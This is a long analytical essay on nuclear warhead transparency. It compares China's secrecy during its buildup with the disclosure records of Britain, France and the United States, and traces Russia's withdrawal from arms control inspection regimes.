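Hui Zhang, a nuclear specialist at Harvard, estimates that China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has about 620 now. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimated roughly 600 in July in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*. The US Defense Department expects more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, and The Loop's *What the two-peer nuclear challenge means for NATO and European security* gives a projection of 1,500 by 2035.

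The American forecast for 2030 assumes that production speeds up. China added about 47 warheads a year between 2019 and 2026, and at that pace it would have only about 810 in 2030. If the arsenal instead kept growing by about 11.5% a year, its average rate over that period, it would reach roughly 960.

Even the growth since 2019 is uncertain. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment writes in *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the stockpile has almost tripled by US government assessments, whereas by Zhang's figures it has slightly more than doubled. Much of the difference probably comes from the starting point, since American intelligence put the 2019 total in the low 200s. China could settle the question by publishing its 2019 total, which would be of little use to an attacker today.

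The United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads, about eight times as many as China. These totals include retired warheads waiting for dismantlement. Without them, the United States has about 3,700, about six times China's total.

The most visible part of the buildup is some 320 new silos for intercontinental missiles in three desert fields. Beijing did not announce them, but American researchers found the fields in commercial satellite photographs in 2021. China can still hide how many of the silos contain a missile. The Loop calls this "quantitative ambiguity", the same term Li used for China's few old silos.

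If each warhead had a 90% chance of destroying the silo it hit, an attacker would need 640 warheads to strike all 320 silos twice. That is about two-fifths of the 1,550 warheads each side could deploy under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, which expired in February 2026. If only 100 silos were full and the attacker knew which, 200 warheads would destroy as many missiles. The attacker would therefore need 440 more warheads if China hid which silos were full.

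China thus still has a strong military reason to withhold a list of its loaded silos. It has only a weak reason to withhold its national warhead total, because the total does not reveal how China divides its warheads among silos, trucks, submarines and storage. China would have less to fear from disclosing even the number of loaded silos if it could launch their missiles before an attack arrived. According to the Defense Department, China has begun building the radars, satellites and command links for this posture, called launch on warning.

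### Parades, test launches and a white paper

China has publicly shown a good deal of its new force. On 25 September 2024 it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, its first such test over the open ocean since 1980. The Pentagon said it had received some advance notice, which it welcomed, while Japan said it had received none. China has no agreement with the United States requiring such warnings, but it has one with Russia, signed in 2009 and extended in 2020, even though Russia has many more nuclear weapons than China.

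China next tested a missile over the Pacific on 6 July 2026, firing it from a submarine. Kristensen and colleagues report that the missile was probably a JL-2 and landed more than 7,200 kilometres from its launch point, in the first test of the type's full range. From waters near China, a JL-2 can reach Alaska and Hawaii but not the continental United States. The Pentagon believes that China has already replaced all its deployed JL-2s with the longer-range JL-3. If so, the launch showed that a Chinese submarine could fire a missile across an ocean, but it gave foreign radars little new information about the missile now at sea. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) treats the test as a reminder of how uncertain China's motives for expanding its force still are.

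On 3 September 2025, China's army drove nuclear missiles through Tiananmen Square in a parade that, for the first time, included land-, sea- and air-launched weapons together. Spectators could see the types of missile and their rough size, but not how many more China had or whether those on display worked. The Soviet air force had exploited the same limit on what spectators can learn from a display when it showed its Bison bombers in 1955.

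Both accounts allow for displays like these. Disclosure that a rival can check is different because it could reveal that the force is smaller or less ready than it looked. China offered no such disclosure at the parade or in the tests.

In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, which Zhang quotes, the Chinese government again described its arsenal as being at the "minimum level required for national security" and promised never to join a nuclear arms race, but it did not say how many warheads it had. China has described its arsenal in much the same terms for decades, applying "minimum" to both 290 warheads and 620, so readers cannot tell whether the word would also apply to 1,500.

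The Chinese government has become slightly more transparent about its nuclear expansion. In mid-March 2026 it announced that it would "strengthen and enlarge" its strategic deterrent, a phrase Zhao quotes in *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe*. Officials had previously preferred to talk about modernisation. The announcement came five years after the silos appeared in satellite photographs.

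Also in March, China took UN representatives and disarmament ambassadors from nearly 20 countries on a tour of the 816 plant in Chongqing, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026). The plant is a vast tunnel complex that China dug into a mountain to make plutonium for bombs, and then abandoned. Tourists have been going there since 2010. The visit may have created some goodwill, but the diplomats could not have learned anything from it about the present arsenal.

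### Talks that stopped and visits that may not happen

In November 2023, American and Chinese officials met in Washington to discuss nuclear arms control. The Americans asked for more openness about the buildup and for practical steps to reduce the risk of war. China did not agree to a second round, and in July 2024 it publicly suspended the talks, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan.

Neither regime type nor military weakness explains the timing of the suspension well. China's missiles were no more vulnerable in July 2024 than in November 2023, and its political system was no more closed. Beijing was using the talks to punish Washington over a separate issue. The suspension also fits the view, common among Chinese scholars, that states must build trust before they disclose the size of their arsenals. But China gave up little by suspending the talks, because it had shown little interest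 in what the Americans wanted from them.

Contacts resumed in 2026. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the Trump administration had been quietly talking to China about its growing arsenal and about suspected nuclear tests. The talks took place mostly on the sidelines of meetings of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

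On 6 October CNN reported that these conversations had included an American push for each country to let the other visit its nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, 2026). A source told CNN that China had raised the idea first, according to a summary by the Singapore broadcaster CNA (2026). The officials had discussed the US Energy Department's national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons, and equivalent Chinese facilities. The Russian agency Sputnik (2026), citing the same CNN report, adds that the Americans were also willing to discuss visits to test sites.

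The talks were informal and at an early stage. Trump and Xi had met in September without discussing the visits, although Trump said he wanted three-way arms control with Russia. Reuters could not confirm CNN's story. On 9 October, a reporter asked Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, whether the story was true and whether China was willing to exchange visits. Her whole answer, according to the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix (2026), was that the reports did not match the facts.

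It isn't clear what Mao was denying. The discussions may never have taken place, or they may have happened differently, for instance with the Americans making the proposal. The ministry might also have used the same words to protect a confidential conversation. Mao did not answer the question about willingness, so China has neither publicly offered visits nor ruled them out. By early December, neither government had announced a visit.

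If China did make the offer, it would resemble the laboratory exchanges of the 1980s and 1990s and fit Li's observation that China is more generous with voluntary visits than with treaty inspections. It would also count against a simple regime account, since a closed government would be inviting its main rival into some of its most secret institutions. But it would not clearly support the weakness account either. A laboratory tour does not show how many missiles are in the desert, so even a state with a vulnerable force could allow one, as China did in the 1980s.

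The choice of site would therefore be informative. A laboratory tour along a prepared route requires little openness from the host. A visit to a test site would bear on a specific American accusation. Access to a silo field, even once and by appointment, would be a significant change, because an attacker most wants to know how many silos are loaded.

### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Xi received Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, the first time the leaders of the three countries had met together. Their declaration has four short points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. On nuclear weapons, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration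 toward Peace* (2026), includes no figures, does not provide for data exchange, visits or inspections, and sets no date for the dialogue.

The line about nuclear war goes back to Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985, and the five recognised nuclear powers had already endorsed it in January 2022. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and would not compel anyone, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said the leaders had told each other their strategic intentions in person. Chinese officials have said since at least 2009 that this kind of transparency matters most.

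In Shenzhen, Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons but did not repeat China's demand that others cut first. This omission, which the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) pointed out, may be more interesting than what he said. For years China has refused arms control talks with the United States and Russia until they make deep cuts, and in October Guancha still presented this as settled policy, calling three-way disarmament talks "unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible".

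This is weak evidence, because a host who wants a harmonious summit has reason to leave out a complaint about two of the guests. China still seems to have made the demand in private. On the morning of the meeting, Trump told Fox News that the Chinese were willing to stop building if the United States would give up 2,000 weapons. That cut would leave the United States with more than 3,000 warheads, about five times China's present total. Trump does not report other people's positions carefully, but if this account is roughly right, China is at least bargaining, which is a different motive from either weakness or regime type.

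China usually argues against three-way talks with the United States and Russia by saying that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. That argument was easier to make with 290 warheads than it will be with 1,500. If Chinese officials keep refusing but give a different reason, that will suggest that size was never their real objection.

### Three explanations of the buildup

Specialists disagree about what China's new nuclear force is for, and whether secrecy should ease depends on its purpose. Cunningham (2023) wrote in *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program* that policymakers and scholars outside China did not know why Beijing was expanding its arsenal so quickly. More evidence has come out since, but it includes no record of the leaders making the decision.

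Zhang gives a military explanation. China's old force, built against Moscow, had almost no capacity to strike back at the United States. After about 2011 Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary, and they decided the size of the new force during Xi's military reforms of 2015–16. They worried most about American counterforce combined with missile defence. A first strike would destroy most of China's missiles, and interceptors might then stop the few that survived. If only two of 20 missiles survive and defences stop one of them, China can retaliate with just one. On Zhang's reading, China's goal is still only a reliable ability to strike back, but this now takes many more weapons.

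The dates support this account. China appears to have decided on the buildup before Trump first took office and well before his 2025 announcement of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield with interceptors in space. Zhang also points to limits that would be odd if China were seeking equality, including weaknesses in readiness and in the submarine force, and considers parity with the United States out of reach.

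Zhao puts more weight on politics. *The Real Reason Behind China's Nuclear Expansion*, a summary of a report that Zhao wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, lists four drivers:

- Beijing increasingly sees the United States as a threat to its existence.
- It wants nuclear weapons to counter political threats as well as military ones.
- Under Xi, a smaller group makes the decisions and relies less on expert advice.
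- Growing authoritarianism makes the leadership feel less secure, because it blames outsiders for every international problem and hears less information that contradicts it.

In an article that Semafor summarised in 2026, Zhao added that Chinese leaders believed perceived weakness was inviting American pressure, and that they wanted to undermine American confidence in the United States' "overall dominance". On this account, the weakness that concerned them lay in how Americans saw China. Nobody can calculate how many silos would change that view, so a government with this aim has no obvious point at which to stop building.

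In December 2012, a month after becoming party leader, Xi gave a speech to the generals who ran China's missiles that fits both explanations. The Japan Times (2024) carried a New York Times account of it, based on an official summary. Xi told the generals to prepare for "military intervention by a powerful enemy", which supports Zhang's explanation. He also called their force a "pillar of our status as a great power", which is closer to Zhao's. The speech is better evidence than the white papers because Xi was not talking to foreigners. But he might have mentioned great-power status anyway, to flatter an important part of the army.

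The third explanation, from American officials and analysts, is that the buildup is a "strategic breakout". Some think China wants parity, while others think it is preparing to coerce its neighbours or fight a limited nuclear war. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), a study from the Livermore research centre, examines Chinese capabilities and writings for signs of parity and three other changes. It finds that China still appears to follow its no-first-use policy in both doctrine and practice. This makes plans for limited nuclear war less likely but is weak evidence about parity, since a country can match its rival's numbers without intending to use nuclear weapons first.

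*Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao, 2026) suggests how officials can reach such different conclusions from the same missiles. Zhao explains that mainstream Chinese analysts judge how aggressive a nuclear strategy is by whether it uses nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it aims to win a nuclear war. They find the United States more aggressive by both standards, because Washington keeps the option of first use and wants to be able to destroy enemy missiles before they land on American cities. American officials regard this as sensible protection, and they worry that China might threaten to use nuclear weapons first if it were losing a conventional war over Taiwan. Perry World House quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, promising limited nuclear options "that advantage us", which to a Chinese analyst would sound like confirmation that the United States is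 more aggressive.

These explanations lead to different expectations about transparency. If Zhang is right, China could safely publish a total once enough of its force would survive an attack, and American restraint on missile defence would let it do so sooner. If China is seeking parity, it would have reason to keep its numbers secret until it had nearly caught up, to avoid provoking an American buildup, and could then publish them with pride. Openness is least likely to come by itself if Zhao is right, because the leadership's insecurity does not depend on the number of missiles. But Zhao thinks the secrecy can change, and recommends specific transparency measures that both governments could adopt before any treaty.

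Zhao also observes that many senior Chinese officials and experts are uninformed about the country's nuclear strategy. This secrecy may be partly meant to guard against spies, but other nuclear powers brief their senior officials and still keep their submarines hidden. A government that excludes its own experts also loses the people who could tell it which facts are safe to publish. Zhao's observation is the best recent evidence that regime type explains resistance to transparency, and it concerns secrecy inside China more than secrecy towards Washington.

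### Why the result is still open

China still has not published a warhead total, although its force is much stronger than it was in 2019. This is modest evidence against the weakness account. Suppose a state in the middle of a buildup has a 70% chance of staying silent if the weakness account is right and a 95% chance if the regime account is right. Someone who initially thought the two accounts equally likely would then put the probability of the regime account at about 58%. If China's force were clearly safe and the weakness account implied only a 30% chance of silence, that figure would be 76%.

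It is not yet clear that China's nuclear force could survive an attack. China is still outnumbered by about eight to one, although that ratio matters less than how many of its missiles would survive. An attack with two accurate warheads per silo would leave about three of 320 missiles, so the silos alone do not give China a secure deterrent. China also depends on mobile launchers, on submarines that Zhang considers a weak point, and on a warning system that is still under construction.

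The threshold may also move as American defences improve. If 60 Chinese warheads survived a first strike and American defences stopped half of them, 30 would get through. If Golden Dome stopped 90%, only six would. Chinese planners in 2026 have to guess how well a system that does not yet exist will work, and cautious ones will assume that it works well. Analysts should judge survivability against the defences the United States has deployed. Otherwise, China could cite each new American interceptor to justify its silence, and the test would mean nothing.

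A state may also be most secretive while it is building up its forces. An enemy that knows the construction schedule can work out when the force will be hardest to attack, and might act or start its own programme before then. A published total also gives other governments a baseline from which to demand a freeze. These motives should fade when construction ends. They would also apply to a democracy in the same position, so secrecy during the buildup is weaker evidence about the role of regime type than secrecy afterwards would be.

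Zhao finds that as China's arsenal grew, decision-making became more centralised and the country more authoritarian, although the party stayed in power. This also weakens the test, which assumes that the political system stayed the same. If greater strength pushed China towards openness while tighter control pushed it towards secrecy, the two effects could have cancelled out. An observer would then see no change and might wrongly conclude that strength made no difference.

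China's response to some requests can help distinguish between the two explanations before the buildup ends. One such request is for regular notice of missile launches, which reveals nothing about which silos are full or where the mobile launchers are. China has given Russia such notice for years, so neither its political system nor its bureaucratic habits prevent it. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) reports that Xi called in Shenzhen for the three countries to set up ways of communicating in a crisis and preventing misjudgment. If China refuses the same launch-notice arrangement with the United States in the promised dialogue, distrust of Washington or a wish for something in return will be a more likely reason than the vulnerability of its missiles.

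## Warhead disclosure by Britain, France and the United States

Britain, France and the United States all published warhead figures and later withheld some of them. They were democracies throughout, so a change of regime cannot explain why they became more secretive. This makes them a clearer comparison than China, whose political system became more restrictive while its arsenal grew.

### Britain's ceilings

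The Labour government elected in 1997 made openness a distinct part of its nuclear policy, according to Grand. In its 1998 defence review it announced that Britain had "fewer than 200 operationally available" warheads and would put at most 48 on each of its four missile submarines. Two years later it published an account of its past plutonium production. Analysts still argued about the size of the stockpile because they could not tell which warheads "operationally available" excluded.

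In 2010 a new British government said the country had no more than 225 warheads in total, which it planned to reduce to no more than 180 by the mid-2020s. It later published limits on the part of the force in use. *Going Ballistic*, published by RUSI, a London defence institute, gives these limits as 120 operational warheads, with no more than 40 warheads and eight missiles on each submarine.

A published limit on warheads is less informative than a published count. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that Britain's reduction to 180 warheads apparently never happened. Britain could keep about 225 warheads without exceeding its published limit, and no foreign inspector could have noticed that the cuts had stalled.

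In March 2021 Boris Johnson's government raised Britain's warhead ceiling to 260, 16% above the old limit and 44% above the abandoned target. The Federation of American Scientists' *British Defense Review Ends Nuclear Reductions Era* (2021) calls this the first increase by a Western nuclear power since the Cold War. Johnson later said that 260 was "a ceiling; it is not a target", according to Salisbury CND, a local disarmament group. The government also announced in its *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* that it would stop giving figures for the operational stockpile and for the warheads and missiles on submarines.

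Britain still publishes a maximum for its whole stockpile but no longer says how much of it is ready for use. Since 2023 the government has put all its nuclear programmes into a single line of the defence estimates. The Federation of American Scientists points out that this keeps outsiders from seeing what the new warhead costs. The government also protected nuclear spending from cuts elsewhere in the defence budget, so secrecy may not have been the purpose of the change.

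### What a missile defence planner wants to know

The British government argued that withholding the operational figures "complicates the calculations of potential aggressors" and makes a first strike less likely. Li defended China's silence about its silo-based missiles in much the same way. The argument suits Britain less well, because Britain always has a submarine on patrol. An enemy planning a first strike would have to find that submarine, and knowing how many warheads it carries would not help.

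Ben Wallace, then the defence secretary, gave a more convincing reason in a BBC interview quoted by the Arms Control Association. He cited Russian investment in missile defence and new offensive weapons. If a surprise attack destroyed the submarines in port, Britain might have to retaliate with only the one at sea. Under the old limits, a Russian planner knew that this submarine carried at most 40 warheads. If stopping each warhead took two interceptors, Russia would need 80. Even a return to the 1998 limit of 48 warheads would raise that to 96, and without a published limit the planner has to guess how many Russia needs.

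The national total is much less useful to the same planner, since 40 warheads are only 18% of 225 and the rest could be in port or in storage. Britain kept publishing the total but hid the more useful number. This fits the weakness account if "weak" includes a force that would survive an attack but might not get through the enemy's defences. Grand predicted in 2003 that missile defences would lead threatened countries to withhold details of their forces, although Grand had China and Russia in mind.

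Ministers may have had other motives. BASIC, a British think tank that works on nuclear weapons, thinks they wanted to give defence planners the "wiggle room" that other nuclear states have. The Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* suggests that American secrecy in 2019 and 2020 had given Britain political cover. Such cover would help explain why the change was politically easy in 2021, but not why ministers wanted it.

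### France stops publishing

France began substantial disclosure in 1994, when President Mitterrand announced that the country had about 500 warheads, listed its missiles and aircraft, and said that it had carried out 192 nuclear tests. A detailed list the following year raised the number of tests to 204 by including 12 safety tests. Outside estimates had ranged from 173 to 192, so foreign governments learned something new from the list. Kristensen's *Nuclear Transparency and the Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* records that France gave its stockpile as 300 warheads in 2008 and again in 2015.

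In a speech in February 2020, Macron (2020) contrasted France and its allies with states that deliberately chose "opaque" nuclear postures. But on 2 March 2026, at Île Longue, the base of the French missile submarines, he said that he had ordered an increase in the number of warheads. He immediately added that France would no longer give out figures for its arsenal, as it had in the past (Macron, 2026, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*).

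The only reason Macron gave for the silence was that it would "cut short any speculation". This is odd, because analysts now have to speculate about a number that French presidents used to disclose. He explained the increase more fully, citing his rivals' improving defences, the rise of regional powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the possibility that adversaries might act together. According to *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the increase will be the first in French warheads since 1992.

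Fayet (2026) notes in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l’épreuve d’un nouvel ordre européen* that Macron gave no number or date for the increase. The armed forces minister later spoke of producing the new warheads by about 2030. France has not announced additional submarines or aircraft, so it might put more warheads on each submarine missile or build more air-launched missiles. Macron also left out the usual statement that France would aim at an enemy's "centres of power", which makes French doctrine vaguer.

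Fayet calls the decision to stop publishing figures ambivalent. It keeps adversaries uncertain and leaves France more room in any future arms control talks. But France had been able to claim a kind of moral superiority over more secretive powers, and it has now given opponents of nuclear weapons and dissatisfied members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty an easy reason to criticize it.

Macron became more open with allies in the same speech. He said that senior British officials had attended a French nuclear air force exercise that winter, for the first time. He offered Germany joint exercises and visits to strategic sites, and named six other European countries that had agreed to talks. A habitually secretive government would be unlikely to do this. France seems to have chosen what to share with each audience based on what that audience might do with the information, as the weakness account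 would predict.

French democracy did not prevent the change either. The press and the opposition were free to object, but Fayet found that the speech's main announcements drew no major criticism in France.

### Submarines and powerful friends

Kristensen and colleagues estimate that France had 290 warheads in early 2026. China had about the same number in 2019 but had never published a total. Part of the reason is where the two countries kept their weapons.

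France has had at least one missile submarine at sea at all times since 1972, and publishing a warhead total does not help an enemy find it. Under Britain's old limits, the submarine on patrol could carry up to 40 warheads. It could still have fired them if an enemy had destroyed every warhead in port and in storage, whether the enemy thought Britain had 150 warheads or 225. China's older long-range missiles stood in silos, so publishing a total was riskier for China.

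Both countries also had a powerful ally in the United States, which already knew a great deal about the British force. Britain and the United States have cooperated on nuclear weapons under a 1958 agreement, and Britain designs its warheads to fit the American Trident system. Britain has also assigned its weapons to NATO's defence since 1962, so an enemy that destroyed them would still face American ones. France takes no part in NATO's nuclear mission, but Macron acknowledged that the mission helps to protect France. China had no ally of comparable strength, and the United States was the country it feared.

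These advantages weaken the comparison as evidence that regime type explains transparency. Britain and France differed from China in their submarines and alliances as well as their political systems, and any of these differences could have made it easier to publish their warhead totals. India, a democracy without a comparable submarine force or nuclear protector, does not publish its total.

Submarines and alliances make disclosure safer, but a government also needs a reason to disclose. In Britain and France, a secure force probably made disclosure tolerable, and democratic politics provided the reason. British ministers report to Parliament on the nuclear programme every year, and the French parliament receives details of nuclear forces with the defence budget.

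The alliance looked less dependable by the time France stopped disclosing its warhead numbers. Macron said that recent American strategy documents showed a change of priorities and encouraged Europe to look after its own security. Doubt about the alliance cannot explain Britain's 2021 decision to disclose less, however, which ministers took while reaffirming their nuclear cooperation with Washington. Both governments were worried about enemy missile defences when they made their decisions.

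### Release and refusal in Washington

The United States has much less reason to fear publishing its warhead total than Britain or France does. In May 2010 the Obama administration disclosed the current size of the American arsenal for the first time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Size of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Remains Classified* explains that later administrations have decided year by year whether to publish the figure.

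| Date of decision | President | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | Obama | Released: 5,113 warheads in September 2009 |
| March 2018 | Trump | Released: 3,822 in September 2017 |
| 2019 and 2020 | Trump | Refused |
| October 2021 | Biden | Released: 3,750 in September 2020 |
| 2022 to early 2024 | Biden | Refused |
| Later in 2024 | Biden | Released: 3,748 in September 2023 |

Neither strength nor regime type explains this pattern. The US arsenal shrank by only 74 warheads, or 2%, between 2017 and 2023, while the government changed its policy four times. Changes of president don't fully explain it either, since Trump and Biden each released some figures and withheld others. In *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) write that publication largely depends on the "whims of the administration in power".

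Some of the refusals have partial explanations. Both the Pentagon and the Energy Department must approve a release, and in 2019 the Pentagon refused although the Energy Department had not objected, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2019). The Federation of American Scientists' *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home* suggests that the 2022 refusal was probably a reaction to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. That explanation would fit a version of the weakness account in which threats make even strong states more secretive, but the war was still going on when the administration published the figures in 2024.

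The secrecy concealed very little. When the US government released its 2020 and 2023 figures, they were within 50 warheads of the Federation of American Scientists' estimates. The Federation had estimated that 1,336 retired warheads were waiting for dismantlement, but its *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* reports that the 2024 release pointed to about 2,000. An adversary would presumably care less about retired warheads than about those still in service.

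The Federation had been asking for the numbers for years and published the government's refusals. Its campaign shows the strength and the limits of democratic pressure, because a private group could embarrass the government but could not force it to answer. The Federation had a good opportunity to embarrass it in May 2023, when G7 leaders at a summit in Hiroshima praised the United States, France and Britain for providing data on the size of their arsenals. Washington had refused a request for its latest figures that spring and refused another soon after the summit, while Britain had already stopped giving its operational figures.

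The count for September 2023 was still the latest official American total in early 2026. The United States also stopped publishing figures on its deployed long-range forces after May 2023, in response to Russia's suspension of its participation in New START.

### Totals that nobody checked

No foreign inspector has ever verified the total stockpile of Britain, France or the United States. The closest exception is the American long-range force, which Russia could inspect under New START. The two countries carried out 328 inspections between them before the treaty's suspension. The last American declaration listed 1,419 deployed warheads, about 38% of the national stockpile, though the treaty counted each bomber as carrying one warhead whatever its real load. The treaty's limits did not cover short-range bombs or warheads in storage.

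Britain and France did not take part in these treaties. International inspectors have visited their civilian nuclear plants for decades, but those visits cannot show how many warheads the armed forces have. Outsiders can roughly check a declared warhead total by comparing it with the amount of plutonium the country has produced. Britain has published its plutonium production history, although Grand warns that such accounts are less reliable for the early years. France had not done so when Grand was writing in 2003.

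These governments therefore risked fairly little by publishing totals. They chose which number to release, often a rounded ceiling, and could stop whenever they liked. Their openness is weak evidence that they would admit inspectors to warhead stores. Both the British papers of 1932 and the American retreat from "anytime, anywhere" inspections suggest that democracies can find inspection much harder to accept than publishing totals.

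### Announcing cuts and hiding increases

Governments may also publish figures mainly when the figures make them look good. France, Britain and the United States began publishing while their arsenals were shrinking, and Grand notes that all three produced brochures for international meetings to publicise their disarmament. France said it would stop disclosing its numbers in the same speech in which it announced an increase. Britain fits this pattern less well, because it announced its higher ceiling. The American record is mixed. The figures the United States withheld in 2019 and 2020 included a small increase of 20 warheads, but the Biden administration published figures in 2024 even though they showed that it had dismantled only 69 warheads the year before, the fewest since 1994.

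This explanation does not work for China, which did not publish a warhead total even when doing so would have supported its claim to want only a minimum deterrent. The contrast favours regime type as the explanation, but it is also consistent with military weakness, since China's silos are vulnerable to attack.

The French decision also affects how much weight to put on China's silence in future. France had submarines safely at sea both before and after March 2026, so a survivable force did not guarantee openness even in a democracy. In the earlier example, a state with a safe force had a 30% chance of staying silent under the weakness account, and China's silence then put the probability of the regime account at 76%. If an observer raises that 30% to 50% because of the French case, the probability of the regime account falls to about 66%. China's much longer record remains harder to explain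 by threats alone, because China never published a total even in the calmer years when Britain and France did.

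## Russia's withdrawal from arms control transparency

Unlike Britain and France, Russia accepted treaty inspections of its nuclear weapons for years. Between 2011 and 2020, American officers regularly visited its bases to count the warheads on its missiles. Russia also let NATO countries inspect its army and photograph its territory from the air. Between 2007 and 2023, it gave up these arrangements one by one.

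Russia was much weaker than NATO in conventional forces during this period but about equal to the United States in long-range nuclear weapons. If weakness makes a state secretive, Russia should have closed its army to inspection before its missiles.

| Agreement | What other governments learned | How Russia pulled back |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty | Numbers and locations of tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, with inspections | Suspended December 2007; left the joint group March 2015; withdrew November 2023 |
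| Vienna Document | Yearly figures on troops, weapons and budgets; notice of large exercises | Frequent snap exercises from 2013; no yearly figures from 2023 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Aerial photographs | Limited some flights from 2010 and 2014; left December 2021 |
| New START | Warhead counts, missile movements, inspections of bases | Refused inspections August 2022; suspended the treaty February 2023; treaty expired February 2026 |
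| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Readings from monitoring stations | Withdrew its ratification November 2023 but kept the stations running |

### Tanks, troops and snap exercises

The Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty of 1990 gave NATO and the Soviet bloc equal ceilings, including 20,000 tanks each between the Atlantic and the Urals. Every year the members exchanged lists of their heavy weapons and their locations, and inspectors could arrive at short notice to check the lists. This equality ended when the Soviet bloc broke up. Russia's share of its side's ceiling was only 6,400 tanks, and by 2004 most of Moscow's former allies had joined NATO.

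The members signed an updated treaty in 1999, but NATO governments would not ratify it until Russia pulled its troops out of Georgia and Moldova. In an April 2007 speech, Vladimir Putin attacked American plans for missile defences in Eastern Europe and announced that Russia would stop complying with the original treaty. Inspections of Russian forces ended when the suspension took effect that December. Putin had a real grievance about the military balance, but he also seems to have used the treaty to pressure Washington over missile defence.

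The United States and its NATO allies kept sending Russia their own figures for almost four years, then stopped in November 2011. When Russia left the treaty's joint consultative group in 2015 and formally withdrew from the treaty in 2023, the other parties lost little information, because Russia had supplied almost none since 2007.

The Vienna Document, a set of rules that European governments, the United States and Canada first agreed in 1990, remained in use longer. States must give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops and invite observers to those with at least 13,000. But they don't have to give advance notice of exercises called without warning to the troops involved. Russia revived these snap exercises in 2013. On 26 February 2014 it announced one involving 150,000 troops, and the next day soldiers without insignia seized the Crimean parliament.

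Russia has declared troop numbers for its exercises just below the level at which the Vienna Document requires it to invite observers. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise in 2017, while Western estimates were several times higher. In February 2022 Ukraine used the document's procedure for unusual military activity to ask about the Russian troops massing near its border. Russia did not reply within the required 48 hours, and it invaded later that month.

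Weakness does not explain these last refusals well, because Russia was far stronger than Ukraine and was hiding a planned attack. A democracy planning an invasion would also want to hide its plans.

### Open Skies after 2014

The Open Skies Treaty, based on a 1955 proposal by Eisenhower, was signed in 1992 and took effect in 2002. Members could fly unarmed aircraft over one another's entire territory at 72 hours' notice, and any member could obtain copies of the photographs. American satellites already took better pictures, so the treaty mainly benefited countries without good satellites.

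Russia restricted Open Skies observation flights in a few areas. From 2010 it kept aircraft at least ten kilometres from its borders with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway parts of Georgia that it recognised as states. In 2014 it limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. In September 2019 it refused an American and Canadian flight over a large military exercise. The rest of the country stayed open, including its missile fields, so Russia seems to have been protecting particular forces rather than objecting to foreign cameras in general.

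The United States responded to Russian restrictions on observation flights by limiting Russian flights over Hawaii, and left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020. It blamed the Russian restrictions, but Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also said that Moscow appeared to be using the photographs to choose targets for precision weapons in the United States and Europe. Under the weakness account, this complaint should come from the weaker side, not from the world's strongest military power.

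After the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, Russia asked the remaining members to promise in writing not to pass their photographs to Washington. They did not, and Russia left in December 2021. Its objection was reasonable, since the United States could have kept receiving pictures of Russia through its allies, while Russian aircraft could no longer fly over the United States.

### Counting warheads under New START

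When New START took effect in February 2011, the United States declared 1,800 warheads on 882 deployed missiles and bombers, and Russia declared 1,537 on 521, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*. Russia had 85% as many warheads but only 59% as many missiles and bombers, so destroying one Russian missile or bomber would on average have eliminated more warheads than destroying an American one. But Russia had submarines and mobile launchers, so publishing these totals did not expose it to a disarming strike.

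Under New START, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other 18 times a year, with ten visits to bases with deployed weapons and eight to sites holding only non-deployed ones. According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the hosts at a missile base declared how many warheads were on each missile there, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted for themselves. Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* adds that the hosts could cover the warheads, as long as the number remained visible. Inspectors could therefore confirm the count without seeing the warheads' design.

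Inspecting even one missile per visit could deter cheating. If Russia had secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, ten inspections a year, each of a randomly chosen missile, would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of them.

Both governments evidently used almost every inspection available to them. Each carried out all 18 of its inspections in 2011, according to *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, an American account from 2012. The two countries carried out 328 inspections under the treaty, all before the visits stopped in March 2020. The treaty allowed 324 in its first nine years.

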